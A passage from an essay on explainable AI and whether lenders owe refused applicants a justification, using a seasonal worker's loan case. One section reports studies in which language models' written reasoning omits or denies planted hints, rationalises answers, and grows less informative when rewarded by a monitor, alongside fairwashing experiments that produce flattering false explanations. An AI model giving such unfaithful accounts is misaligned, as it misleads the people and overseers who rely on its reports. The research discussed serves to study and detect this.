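A bank that follows Rudin's advice would have the best available description of its model, but that description would not answer the seasonal worker's complaint. The Shapley shares, the counterfactuals and the formula all show that her score depends on how often she moved. None of them gives a reason for or against counting her moves.

Tracing the features inside a network would not show that its decision was justified. If a graph showed a feature for "unstable address" feeding into one for "likely to default", someone would still have to judge whether that intermediate step was fair to people with seasonal jobs. Even when a decision depends on race, where the objection seems obvious, judging it requires a standard from outside the model. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual can reveal such a dependence but does not by itself prove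 illegal discrimination, because the law sometimes allows a justification.

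## When stated reasons differ from the causes of the decision

The good reasons for a decision may also be the actual reasons for it, but Freiesleben and König note that in explainable AI the two very often differ.

An account can therefore be faithful or not, and it can justify the decision or not. The table below gives an example of each combination and adds a second applicant, who has an income of 30, four missed payments and no changes of address. The formula gives her a 2.9 per cent chance of repaying. Without the missed payments, it would have given her 62.2 per cent, and the bank would have lent to her.

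| What the bank writes | Faithful to the formula? | Does it justify the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| To the second applicant: "You missed four payments." | Yes | Yes |
| To the seasonal worker: "You lost three points for six changes of address and one for a missed payment." | Yes | No, because she moved for work |
| To the seasonal worker: "You missed a payment." | No, because it omits the largest factor | It appears to |
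| To the seasonal worker: "You live in the wrong part of town." | No, because the formula has no such input | No |

The letter that cites only the missed payment is accurate but misleading. The missed payment did take a point off her score, and lenders have good reason to care about missed payments. But readers will conclude that she would have got the loan with a clean record, when the bank would still have refused her, at 10.0 per cent. She could spend weeks proving that the missed payment was a clerical mistake and still not get the loan.

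A full rationalisation, such as a letter citing her second outstanding loan, goes further because its stated reasons played no part in the decision. An unfaithful account that seems to justify the refusal is the hardest of the four combinations to catch. The letter about the missed payment looks like good practice, whereas the remark about the wrong part of town would provoke a complaint.

### Whether a duty to justify rewards rationalisation

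One argument against a duty to justify decisions is that it could lead to more letters that misstate the real reasons. People usually judge an explanation by whether it convinces them, and respectable reasons tend to convince better than embarrassing ones. If nobody checks which reasons actually led to the decision, a bank that wants applicants to accept its letters will learn to cite the respectable ones. A system trained on readers' approval will learn to do the same.

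In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. They complain that many researchers conflate the two. They also argue, with good grounds, that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. A reader's approval therefore shows only that the explanation is plausible.

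They also warn against treating an account's helpfulness to users as evidence that it gives the real causes of a decision. They imagine a question-answering system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would place more trust in answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlighted words had no effect on the answers.

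Elton describes two research groups that built networks to classify nodules in lung scans as cancerous or not. The networks also score features that clinicians look at, such as the nodule's roundness and the sharpness of its margin. Both groups claimed that these scores explained the diagnosis because the network computes both from the same early layers. Elton points out that neither group presented evidence that the scores were related to the diagnosis. He proposes measuring the relation with mutual information, a statistic that is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. A value of zero would show that the scores were unrelated to the diagnosis. But a high value would not prove that the network used the scores to reach the diagnosis, since two outputs computed from the same image can agree without either influencing the other.

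Respectable reasons are not always more convincing. An admission that embarrasses the bank may be more credible than a smooth letter, and an applicant who knows that her record is clean will not believe a letter about missed payments. But the bank chooses the explanation and can pick one that is unlikely to draw a complaint. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan with twice the income, rather than that she would have received it as a member of another group. Such a bank may not have to lie, because a refusal usually has several true counterfactuals. The seasonal worker's bank could truthfully tell her that an income of 100 would have been enough, without mentioning her moves.

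The last step, from respectable reasons to systematic rationalisation, has experimental support. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that looks for a flattering account of an unfair model. The account takes the form of a short list of if-then rules that imitates the model's decisions. The program searches for lists that make this sum small:

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

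Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give different outcomes. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. $K$ is the number of rules. A dishonest operator raises $\beta$ to make the rules look fairer, though they then agree with the model somewhat less often.

They tried this on a model that used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Among the people whose decisions the operator had to explain, the model's unfairness between men and women was 13 percentage points. The best rule list gave the same outcome as the model for 90.8 per cent of these people, but its unfairness was only 5.8 points. An auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence placed sex second in the model and last in the rule list. On records of criminal defendants, the program cut the unfairness between racial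 groups from 17 to 8 points, but its rules matched the model in only 74.8 per cent of cases, a mismatch that an auditor who compared the two would notice.

Explaining one decision at a time made it easier for the operator to produce explanations that looked fair. With $\beta$ at 0.9, the program found a rule list for every one of the 2,634 rejected women it was run on. Each list reproduced the woman's rejection and showed no unfairness among people similar to her. A list that has to reproduce only one refusal has few requirements to meet, and the same is true of a refusal letter.

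Aïvodji and colleagues had noticed that their rule lists fitted slightly worse on people outside the group that had demanded an explanation, which might have helped to expose the lists. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) showed that such accounts can also fit people outside that group and can carry over to other models. The researchers expect detection to be difficult in practice. They suggest measuring the risk in advance by computing how widely unfairness varies among all the simple accounts that agree well with a model. If the range is wide, the operator has many flattering accounts to choose from.

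These experiments show what a dishonest operator could do, but they don't measure how many operators do it. Operators can also produce rationalisations without being dishonest. A bank might do so by trying several explanation methods and keeping the one that draws the fewest complaints.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models are the best systems for testing the argument's predictions, because they can give reasons in words. Many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. A model computes its answer from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so both the chain of thought and anything in the prompt can affect the answer.

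Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by arranging the multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. It gave other grounds for the wrong option, so it was a rationalisation.

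Those models are now old, and they were not trained as reasoning models. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of planted hint. They looked only at cases in which the hint had changed the answer, and measured how often the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

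Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 exam questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. One hint, for example, was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another was what looked like the answer key. The hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters each were 24.7 percentage points apart, which suggests that training matters more.

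The rate at which the written reasoning acknowledged hints also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4 per cent for hints that presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access, 53.9 per cent for a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent for claims that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Unauthorised access was the least respectable of the three sources but was acknowledged most often, so the result does not fit the claim that systems always cite respectable reasons. It does show that their accounts are incomplete.

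None of these percentages is a fixed property of a model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 39 per cent of cases in Chen and colleagues' test, 59 per cent in another study that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8 per cent in Young's test. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to blunter hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The method of counting also makes a large difference. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9 per cent when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, but 97.3 per cent under a second procedure that began by searching for telltale phrases. The two counts can differ because a text can mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

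The result for final answers is more worrying for people who receive decisions, because the final answer is often all they read. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, and a keyword count cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a refused applicant who saw only the final answer would not learn what had influenced the decision.

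In some cases, a model's explanation denies using information that influenced its answer, which is worse than not mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, even though they had demonstrably used one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, because a hint might make a model reconsider a question and then reach the hinted answer through steps that really do produce it. An account of those steps would omit the hint but still describe real reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They set out four conditions for faithful reasoning: each step must affect the answer,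 the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must include every critical cause, and they must follow sound standards of reasoning. The last condition is odd, because a report of bad reasoning can still be accurate, and they concede that it is not strictly required. A missing hint clearly violates the condition about critical causes, but further tests are needed to tell whether the reasoning violates the others.

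*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it may answer "yes" both when asked whether town A is larger than town B and when asked whether B is larger than A, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be what settled the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful.

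All of these studies infer the causes of an answer from outside. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses the attribution graphs described earlier to compare a model's account with its internal computation. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum roughly, the other worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

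That account is unfaithful, but it justifies the answer well, because anyone who follows it can confirm that 95 is right. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide. If so, the mismatch arose without any intention to deceive. It is harmless in arithmetic, where the steps prove the result whoever produced them. The seasonal worker cannot check a refusal this way, because nobody can prove from her record that she would default.

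Researchers asked a model for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily work out, and included a suggested answer in the prompt. They found that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to intermediate steps that would lead there. When they changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to fit it. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model's internal computation matched its written steps. The same model can therefore give a faithful account of one calculation and a rationalised account of another in the same confident style.

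People also misreport their own reasons, but Freiesleben and König do not think this justifies accepting the same from machines. Attempts to train models to report their reasons more accurately have had mixed results. Barez and colleagues describe work by Tanneru and colleagues, who penalised inconsistent reasoning during training. This helped in controlled settings, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not reflect what caused their answers. Baker and colleagues found that when developers rewarded models partly on whether a monitor found their reasoning acceptable, the written reasoning became less informative about what the models were doing. This supports the argument that judging explanations by how they look teaches systems to produce explanations that look good.

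Young summarises a different approach by Lyu and colleagues, whose system translates a question into a small computer program and then runs the program to get the answer. The program's steps are a faithful explanation of the answer because they produce it. But an ordinary language model still does the translation, and many questions, including whether frequent moves should count against a borrower, have no obvious translation into a program.

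It is also unclear how much of its own processing a model could report, even with ideal training. In 2026 Anthropic described a small set of internal patterns in its Claude models, each linked to a particular word, that play a special role in the models' processing. Anthropic compares them to the brain activity that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning, as opposed to activity outside their awareness. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), an outside commentary, explains that the researchers were looking for the representations that a model can put into words. If most of the processing lies outside this set, training a model to report honestly could improve its reports about these patterns but do little for its reports about other processing. The addition of 36 and 59 might fall outside the set, though that is a guess.

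Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as an accurate account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, the method or the safety argument relied on the reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI, which they checked more carefully.

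### Changing the cited factor and running the model again

Operators should still give reasons, but they should be required to give good reasons that actually led to the decision, and to test by experiment whether they did. The bank then could not improve its position just by rewriting its letter. If its formula counts moves, the letter would have to say so, and the bank would have to defend counting them or change the formula.

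The experiment is simple in outline. Take the applicant's record, replace each fact cited in the letter with a value that would not count against her, leave everything else alone, and run the same model again. If the outcome changes, the cited facts made the difference. For the seasonal worker, it gives these results:

| Cited in the letter | Record after the change | Probability of repayment | Outcome |
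|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | No missed payments, six moves | 10.0% | Refused |
| Changes of address | One missed payment, no moves | 45.0% | Refused |
| Both | No missed payments, no moves | 69.0% | Approved |
| Second outstanding loan | Unchanged, as the formula does not use it | 3.9% | Refused |

Only the letter that cites both facts passes. In the table, changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so a tester who changed them one at a time and looked only at the outcome would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The tester has to change all the cited facts together, and should look at the probability as well as the outcome.

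Language models raise the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144. If a researcher deletes that step, the model still answers 12. The model may not have used the step, or it may have used it and then switched to a second route to the answer when the step was deleted. Researchers have found such redundant routes in language models and call this switch the Hydra effect.

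The result also depends on which replacement value the tester chooses. Raising the seasonal worker's income to 100 gets her the loan, so a letter giving her income as the reason would pass the test if the bank could choose the value. With an income of 40, the income of the typical applicant used earlier as a baseline, her probability would be only 4.7 per cent. Somebody other than the bank should therefore fix the value before seeing the results.

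Jacovi and Goldberg describe a companion test in which the tester keeps only the factors an account cites, instead of removing them, and checks whether the model still gives the same output. In the loan case, this means giving the typical applicant one missed payment. Her probability falls from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent and the bank refuses her, so the misleading letter passes. But the letter omits that the seasonal worker's moves would have led the bank to refuse her even without the missed payment, and only the removal test reveals this.

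Both tests require access to the version of the model that made the decision, since a retrained model may respond differently. The applicant does not have this access, so the bank, a regulator or a court-appointed expert would have to run the test for her. An outside tester should also submit records that look like ordinary applications, to guard against an attack like Slack and colleagues'.

The altered record has to describe someone who could exist. Freiesleben and König stress that models are unreliable on inputs unlike any in their training data, where even models that fit the same data equally well disagree with one another. An output for an impossible applicant reveals little about how the model treats real ones. Inputs that go together in life therefore cause trouble. Suppose the bank halves the penalty for each move to 0.25 points and adds a new input, which takes off 1.5 points for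 anyone who has lived at their present address for less than a year. The seasonal worker has just moved again. Her log-odds become

$$z = -1 + 1.8 - 1.0 - 1.5 - 1.5 = -3.2$$

so her probability is still 3.9 per cent. The bank honestly writes that it refused her because of the missed payment and her changes of address. A tester removes both and gets 33.2 per cent, still a refusal, because the record now describes a person who has never moved but arrived at her address a few months ago. The honest letter fails.

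If the tester also changes the time at her address, the probability rises to 69.0 per cent and the letter passes. It is easy to see here that the two facts belong together, but with hundreds of inputs the tester needs a theory of which facts would change along with the cited one, and people can disagree about it. For example, if she had never moved for work, she might also have earned less than 36,000 euros. The tester should leave her income unchanged to learn what the formula responded to, but lower it to learn what would have happened to her if she had never moved.

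The test can also make the opposite error and pass a letter that cites a fact merely correlated with the real reason, as in Zerilli's example of race. If the tester changes everything related to the cited fact, the real reason changes too, and so does the outcome. Changing only the cited fact shows that the letter cites the wrong reason, but it may create an impossible record. The tester can learn most by running both versions and reporting where the results differ.

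The test also needs stable outputs. The loan formula always returns the same number for the same record, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A single changed answer may be an accident, so the tester has to compare rates over many runs. Suppose the model refuses an application in 80 of 100 runs with the cited fact and in 76 of 100 without it. Chance alone commonly produces a difference of about 6 points with samples this size, so the 4-point difference is no evidence that the fact mattered. Editing a model's written reasoning is riskier than editing a form. Barez and colleagues warn that a chain of thought with a step removed may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer might change because the text is strange and not because the step is missing.

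*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. In the addition example, if a tester changes 36 to 37, the schoolbook account predicts 96, and a model that adds correctly will answer 96. The account passes every test of this kind, even though the model added by another method. Only a test that alters the internal steps could distinguish the two methods.

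How much this matters depends on who is asking. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful account, since any account simpler than the model loses something. They want researchers to ask whether an account is faithful enough for its use. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will add ten-digit numbers correctly needs to know which method it uses. The seasonal worker needs to know whether her moves counted against her, and changing them in the input, along with any related details, and rerunning the model is enough to find out.

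## Whether the person affected is owed a justification

Removing the cited facts and rerunning the model takes staff time, and an honest letter may embarrass the bank. The seasonal worker can insist on the test or the letter only if the bank owes it to her. That duty has to be argued for, because information can be useful to someone even when nobody is obliged to supply it. Most employees could bargain better if they knew their colleagues' salaries, but few people think this alone obliges the colleagues to tell them.

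Philosophers have proposed several grounds for such a duty. The choice between them determines what the bank has to say and to whom.

### Knowing the rules one lives under

The most discussed argument starts from Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom officials arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, sets beside him the teachers of Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a model that rated teachers, and used the ratings in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh's argument has five premises:

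1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy. This covers three abilities: to put their interests to those who make the rules, to plan their conduct by the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.
2. Where an institution has power over people who cannot avoid it, its decisions are fair and legitimate only if those people have these abilities.
3. Opacity threatens the abilities, whether it comes from a complicated model or a complicated office.
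4. Explanations in terms of the rules protect the abilities better than the alternatives do.
5. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.

It follows that people have a right to explanations from these institutions. Vredenburgh takes the idea of a right from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who sees rights as limits on what decision-makers may do, justified because they prevent unacceptable results. The limits must also be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, so the argument needs a premise about how burdensome they are.

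The second premise covers private institutions that distribute something people can hardly do without. This includes a bank if the seasonal worker needs a loan for the car she takes to work, but not a shop that sells posters.

Vredenburgh thinks that people need two kinds of explanation. A "normative explanation" states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. For the loan, this would be that the bank subtracts points for each change of address because borrowers who moved often have defaulted more. This supplies a large part of a justification, including the link that the seasonal worker has the best chance of refuting. A "causal explanation" states what people generally have to do to achieve the result that the rule rewards, which here means what helps people in her position to keep up repayments. A counterfactual, such as that an income of 100 would have been enough, describes only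 the model. Causal explanations leave less room for gaming than counterfactuals do, because someone who acts on them becomes a better borrower as well as getting a higher score.

One objection to the fourth premise is that evidence of wrongdoing would do as well as an explanation and be less of a burden to provide. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result alone. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known that "red" was evidence of anything. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her for her credit score has the same problem unless she also learns that the employer makes the doubtful assumption that credit scores are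 a sign of trustworthiness.

The fifth premise raises a dilemma. A detailed explanation of a complex system will be useless to most people, while a simple one may leave out what matters. Writing a separate explanation for each person's needs would solve this, but few institutions could afford it. Vredenburgh would instead require only a high-level description of the rules, and give people free access to experts who can help them use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

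Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a high-level description of a system can be enough for someone to challenge its decision. The scheme used averaging to identify people who had claimed too much in benefits, spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then nothing for 13, the rule assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income. This may produce a debt she does not owe. Once she knows the rule, she can refute the debt notice with her payslips, without a record of how the software handled her file.

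In that case, people learned about the rule the software actually applied. Vredenburgh also allows institutions to decide with a complex model and explain with simpler rules that are only approximately true of it. This is too permissive, because rules that omit the deciding factor can mislead an applicant just as the letter about the missed payment did. The premise about cost is plausible for the bank's formula. For a deep network, somebody must check that the simple rules match its decisions on cases like the applicant's, and the bank should include that check in the cost.

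Vredenburgh argues that an institution distributing serious harms or entitlements may not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply with the rules. For ordinary benefits, Vredenburgh accepts more abstract explanations, as long as they leave applicants on a roughly equal footing.

### Consideration and trust

Suppose the seasonal worker is about to emigrate. She will never apply to this bank again and has no time to appeal, so a letter would do little to help her advocate for herself. Many people would still think the bank treated her badly if it refused to say why it had turned her down. Huang and Grote mention several philosophers who doubt that self-advocacy can support the right by itself.

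David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl look for a more basic ground in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025). They argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. These duties concern what to believe, on what grounds, and how to act on it. An opaque model makes them hard to fulfil, because a bank that doesn't know which facts produced a score can't tell whether it has taken the right ones into account. This explains the emigrant's complaint better than Vredenburgh's argument does. The bank wronged her when it let six moves count against her without asking why she had moved. This happened before anyone drafted a letter, so a good letter could reveal the wrong but not undo it.

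According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw also seeks a deeper foundation than self-advocacy. If Dishaw is right that each decision needs its own reasons, a published summary of the lending rules is not enough, and the bank must tell the seasonal worker about her own moves and missed payment.

A duty could also come from how the bank got its information. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge argue that informed consent is an assurance of trust about matters left open. They think people are wrong to treat it as a transaction that is complete once someone agrees, because companies later use personal data in ways nobody could have described at the time. On their account, consent already includes a claim to an explanation afterwards. Suppose the seasonal worker gave the bank her old addresses to confirm her identity. She trusted it not to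 use them against her in ways she would find unreasonable, so when it used them to score her, it owed her an explanation.

Their proposal includes a new profession of "data interpreter", which CPO Magazine describes as a good-faith liaison between the public and the models. This role resembles Vredenburgh's free experts. But their argument covers fewer cases than Vredenburgh's because it rests on trust, which explains little where the person never agreed to anything. Police who score a suspect using a broker's data have not broken a promise to him, yet he seems to have at least as strong a claim to an explanation as a bank's customer.

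### What citizens may demand of power

A different argument holds that justification is owed mainly to the public. Lazar (2022) makes it in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper on democratic duties that contains the Lego castle example. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same in return. He argues that good ends are not enough to make the use of power permissible. Those who hold power must also use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and have a right to it, which he calls authority. He thinks this right comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power.

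Both conditions require publicity, meaning that citizens must be able to find out whether the conditions are met. Legitimacy requires it because nobody can hold an official to a rule without being able to tell whether the official has broken it. To show that authority requires it too, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. If nobody can establish that the stranger is a constable, the order gives you no reason to obey, so the town has failed to give its constables authority.

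Lazar concludes that those who use computational systems to exercise power must be able to explain them to a reasonably competent citizen. The explanations should cover which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats similar cases the same way, and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. They should also show who is responsible and how their authority derives from the public. Because the duty is primarily to the political community, it does not require an individual explanation after every decision. An institution can meet it by explaining the system as a whole, sometimes to elected representatives in private, as when an army uses AI against an enemy.

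Lazar argues that the public needs an account of how a decision came about as well as a justification for it, because a good defence of the outcome does not show how the powerful reached it or whether they had the right to decide. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified, and in that case there is no true justification to give.

The argument is strong for a court or a welfare office, but weaker for the bank. Lazar distinguishes bodies that act in the public's name, companies that govern on the public's behalf (such as platforms that enforce copyright law), and companies that operate with the public's permission. He places ordinary market power in the last category and grants that standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it. On this argument, a private lender with many competitors therefore owes the public rather little. The seasonal worker's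 claim has to rest instead on her need to plan and correct mistakes and on the bank's duty to consider her case properly.

### Reasons a model does not have

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, suspects that people who want a right to explanation are asking for something impossible, in which case there can be no such right. She thinks that an explanation should identify difference-makers, the factors without which the decision would have been different. It may not be possible to identify these reliably in complex models, and even when it is, they may be at the wrong level of detail. A mortgage applicant who learns that her short loan history made the difference still cannot judge whether the decision was fair, because loan history may matter as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it correlates with wealth. To find out, she has to ask for the reason behind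 the factor, and Taylor compares asking a machine for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained.

Huang and Grote cite work showing that counterfactual explanations can capture difference-makers under certain conditions, which answers part of the objection. The rest holds only if the justification must come from the model rather than from the people at the bank who chose its inputs. Taylor allows that a system may reflect its owner's reasons "by proxy", but notes that owners usually keep those reasons secret. That secrecy is a ground for demanding disclosure to applicants, but it does not show that nobody could give them the reasons.

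Taylor recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead. If a lender's decisions consistently favour the rich, that is enough to object to, however the system reached them. This works well for finding discrimination against large and familiar groups, and it is how investigators have always caught employers who never admit to a bias. But it would not have helped the seasonal worker. Even if the bank lent to people with her score as an experiment, the few who repaid might be no more than the model predicted, as in the earlier calibration example. The bank would discover the mistake only by checking whether those few had something in common, and it would be more likely to think of seasonal work if an applicant had objected to the reason in her letter.

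### How much the right would demand

Taylor also worries that a right to explanation would subject companies to a degree of scrutiny that actuaries and bank managers never faced. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, for most kinds of explanation, the right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or a poor means to the goods it is supposed to protect. They also see no justification for singling out automated decisions when similar areas of policy are not subject to the same demand. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but find such cases too rare and scattered to justify something as weighty as a right.

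Part of this objection is fair against arguments aimed only at software. Vredenburgh avoids it because the right she defends also applies to opaque offices. She also replies that many legal systems already require employers and public bodies to give reasons, so the burden must be bearable.

The claim about rarity depends on which decisions one counts. In the earlier example of a bank that is right 99 times in 100, mistakes are rare among all decisions, but 50 of the 200 people it refuses would have repaid. Suppose an honest letter with a checked reason costs 20 euros, and one in five of those 50 people can use it to get the refusal reversed. The bank then spends 4,000 euros on 200 letters to correct ten refusals, or 400 euros per correction. That seems a reasonable amount to spend when someone needs a loan, but not when the mistake is a rejected film recommendation. If only one letter in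 10,000 exposed a mistake, Karlan and Kugelberg would have the stronger argument. They are right that the case for a general duty depends on how often explanations work, which philosophers cannot settle from first principles.

Explanations also achieve nothing if their readers cannot use them. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which we cannot assume lay people have. This is a serious objection to sending applicants a table of Shapley values, because the seasonal worker would have to understand the baseline before she could see why her income counted against her. But if the bank tells her that it marked her down for moving house six times, she can respond without knowing any statistics, because she knows why she moved. Where the explanation does require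 expertise, Vredenburgh proposes providing an expert. Critics of Indiana's automated welfare system complained that claimants had lost this kind of help. Claimants used to ring a caseworker to find out which paper was missing, but after automation they received a notice saying "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

### Aspirin

Alex London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) defends opaque systems by pointing to medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood, yet both drugs have helped patients. London concludes that where people know little about underlying causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients by leaving diseases undiagnosed or leading to needless tests.

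*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* connects this view with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and even a mistaken verdict is then justified because the court followed the procedure. By the same reasoning, each output of a sufficiently accurate model would be justified. This is a moral counterpart of the reliabilism discussed earlier.

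The author, Stefan Buijsman, replies on London's own terms that a model's accuracy does not determine the outcome when a person makes the final decision. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They got 53.9 per cent right, against 55.5 per cent for people without help, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of their disagreements with the system. In another, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those using a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they paid less attention. These results show that accuracy is not enough, but neither comparison tested whether explanations would have helped.

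Lazar finds three features in the medical case that other decisions often lack. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want what their patients want. A lender's interests can conflict with the applicant's. A patient can also decline the aspirin, but the seasonal worker has no choice about being refused.

Doctors could also justify prescribing a drug without knowing its mechanism. A doctor who prescribed lithium could say what illness it was for, how patients in trials had fared, what the side effects were and why this patient was similar enough to benefit. London's examples therefore support using a model that nobody can read, provided that somebody can give reasons like these for relying on it in the case at hand, but they don't support a bank that offers only a score.

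### Whether people know their own reasons

In December 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer then doing research at Google, told Wired that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on an explanation of how an AI system works. He argued that people cannot explain how they do most things either. Employers hire partly on gut feeling, and when asked for their reasons they have to make up a story. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has learned perhaps a billion numbers, and if there were simple rules for the task, programmers would have written them long ago. Hinton wanted regulators to judge systems by performance, using experiments to test whether they are biased or kill fewer people than human drivers.

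Psychologists have a good deal of evidence for his view of people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of it in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and give a reason that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

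In a related study, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked people to assess a job applicant from a file. The researchers varied facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview. The assessors were poor at saying which facts had swayed how much they liked her and how flexible they thought she was, and their reports resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the file. They were much better at saying which facts had swayed their judgments of her intelligence, presumably because they had applied a widely shared idea of what counts as evidence of intelligence.

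In a more dramatic study from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In 354 of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in 13 per cent of these trials, or 26 per cent counting every later sign of suspicion. In the rest, people explained a choice they had not made. One praised the woman's earrings, although the woman originally chosen wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness.

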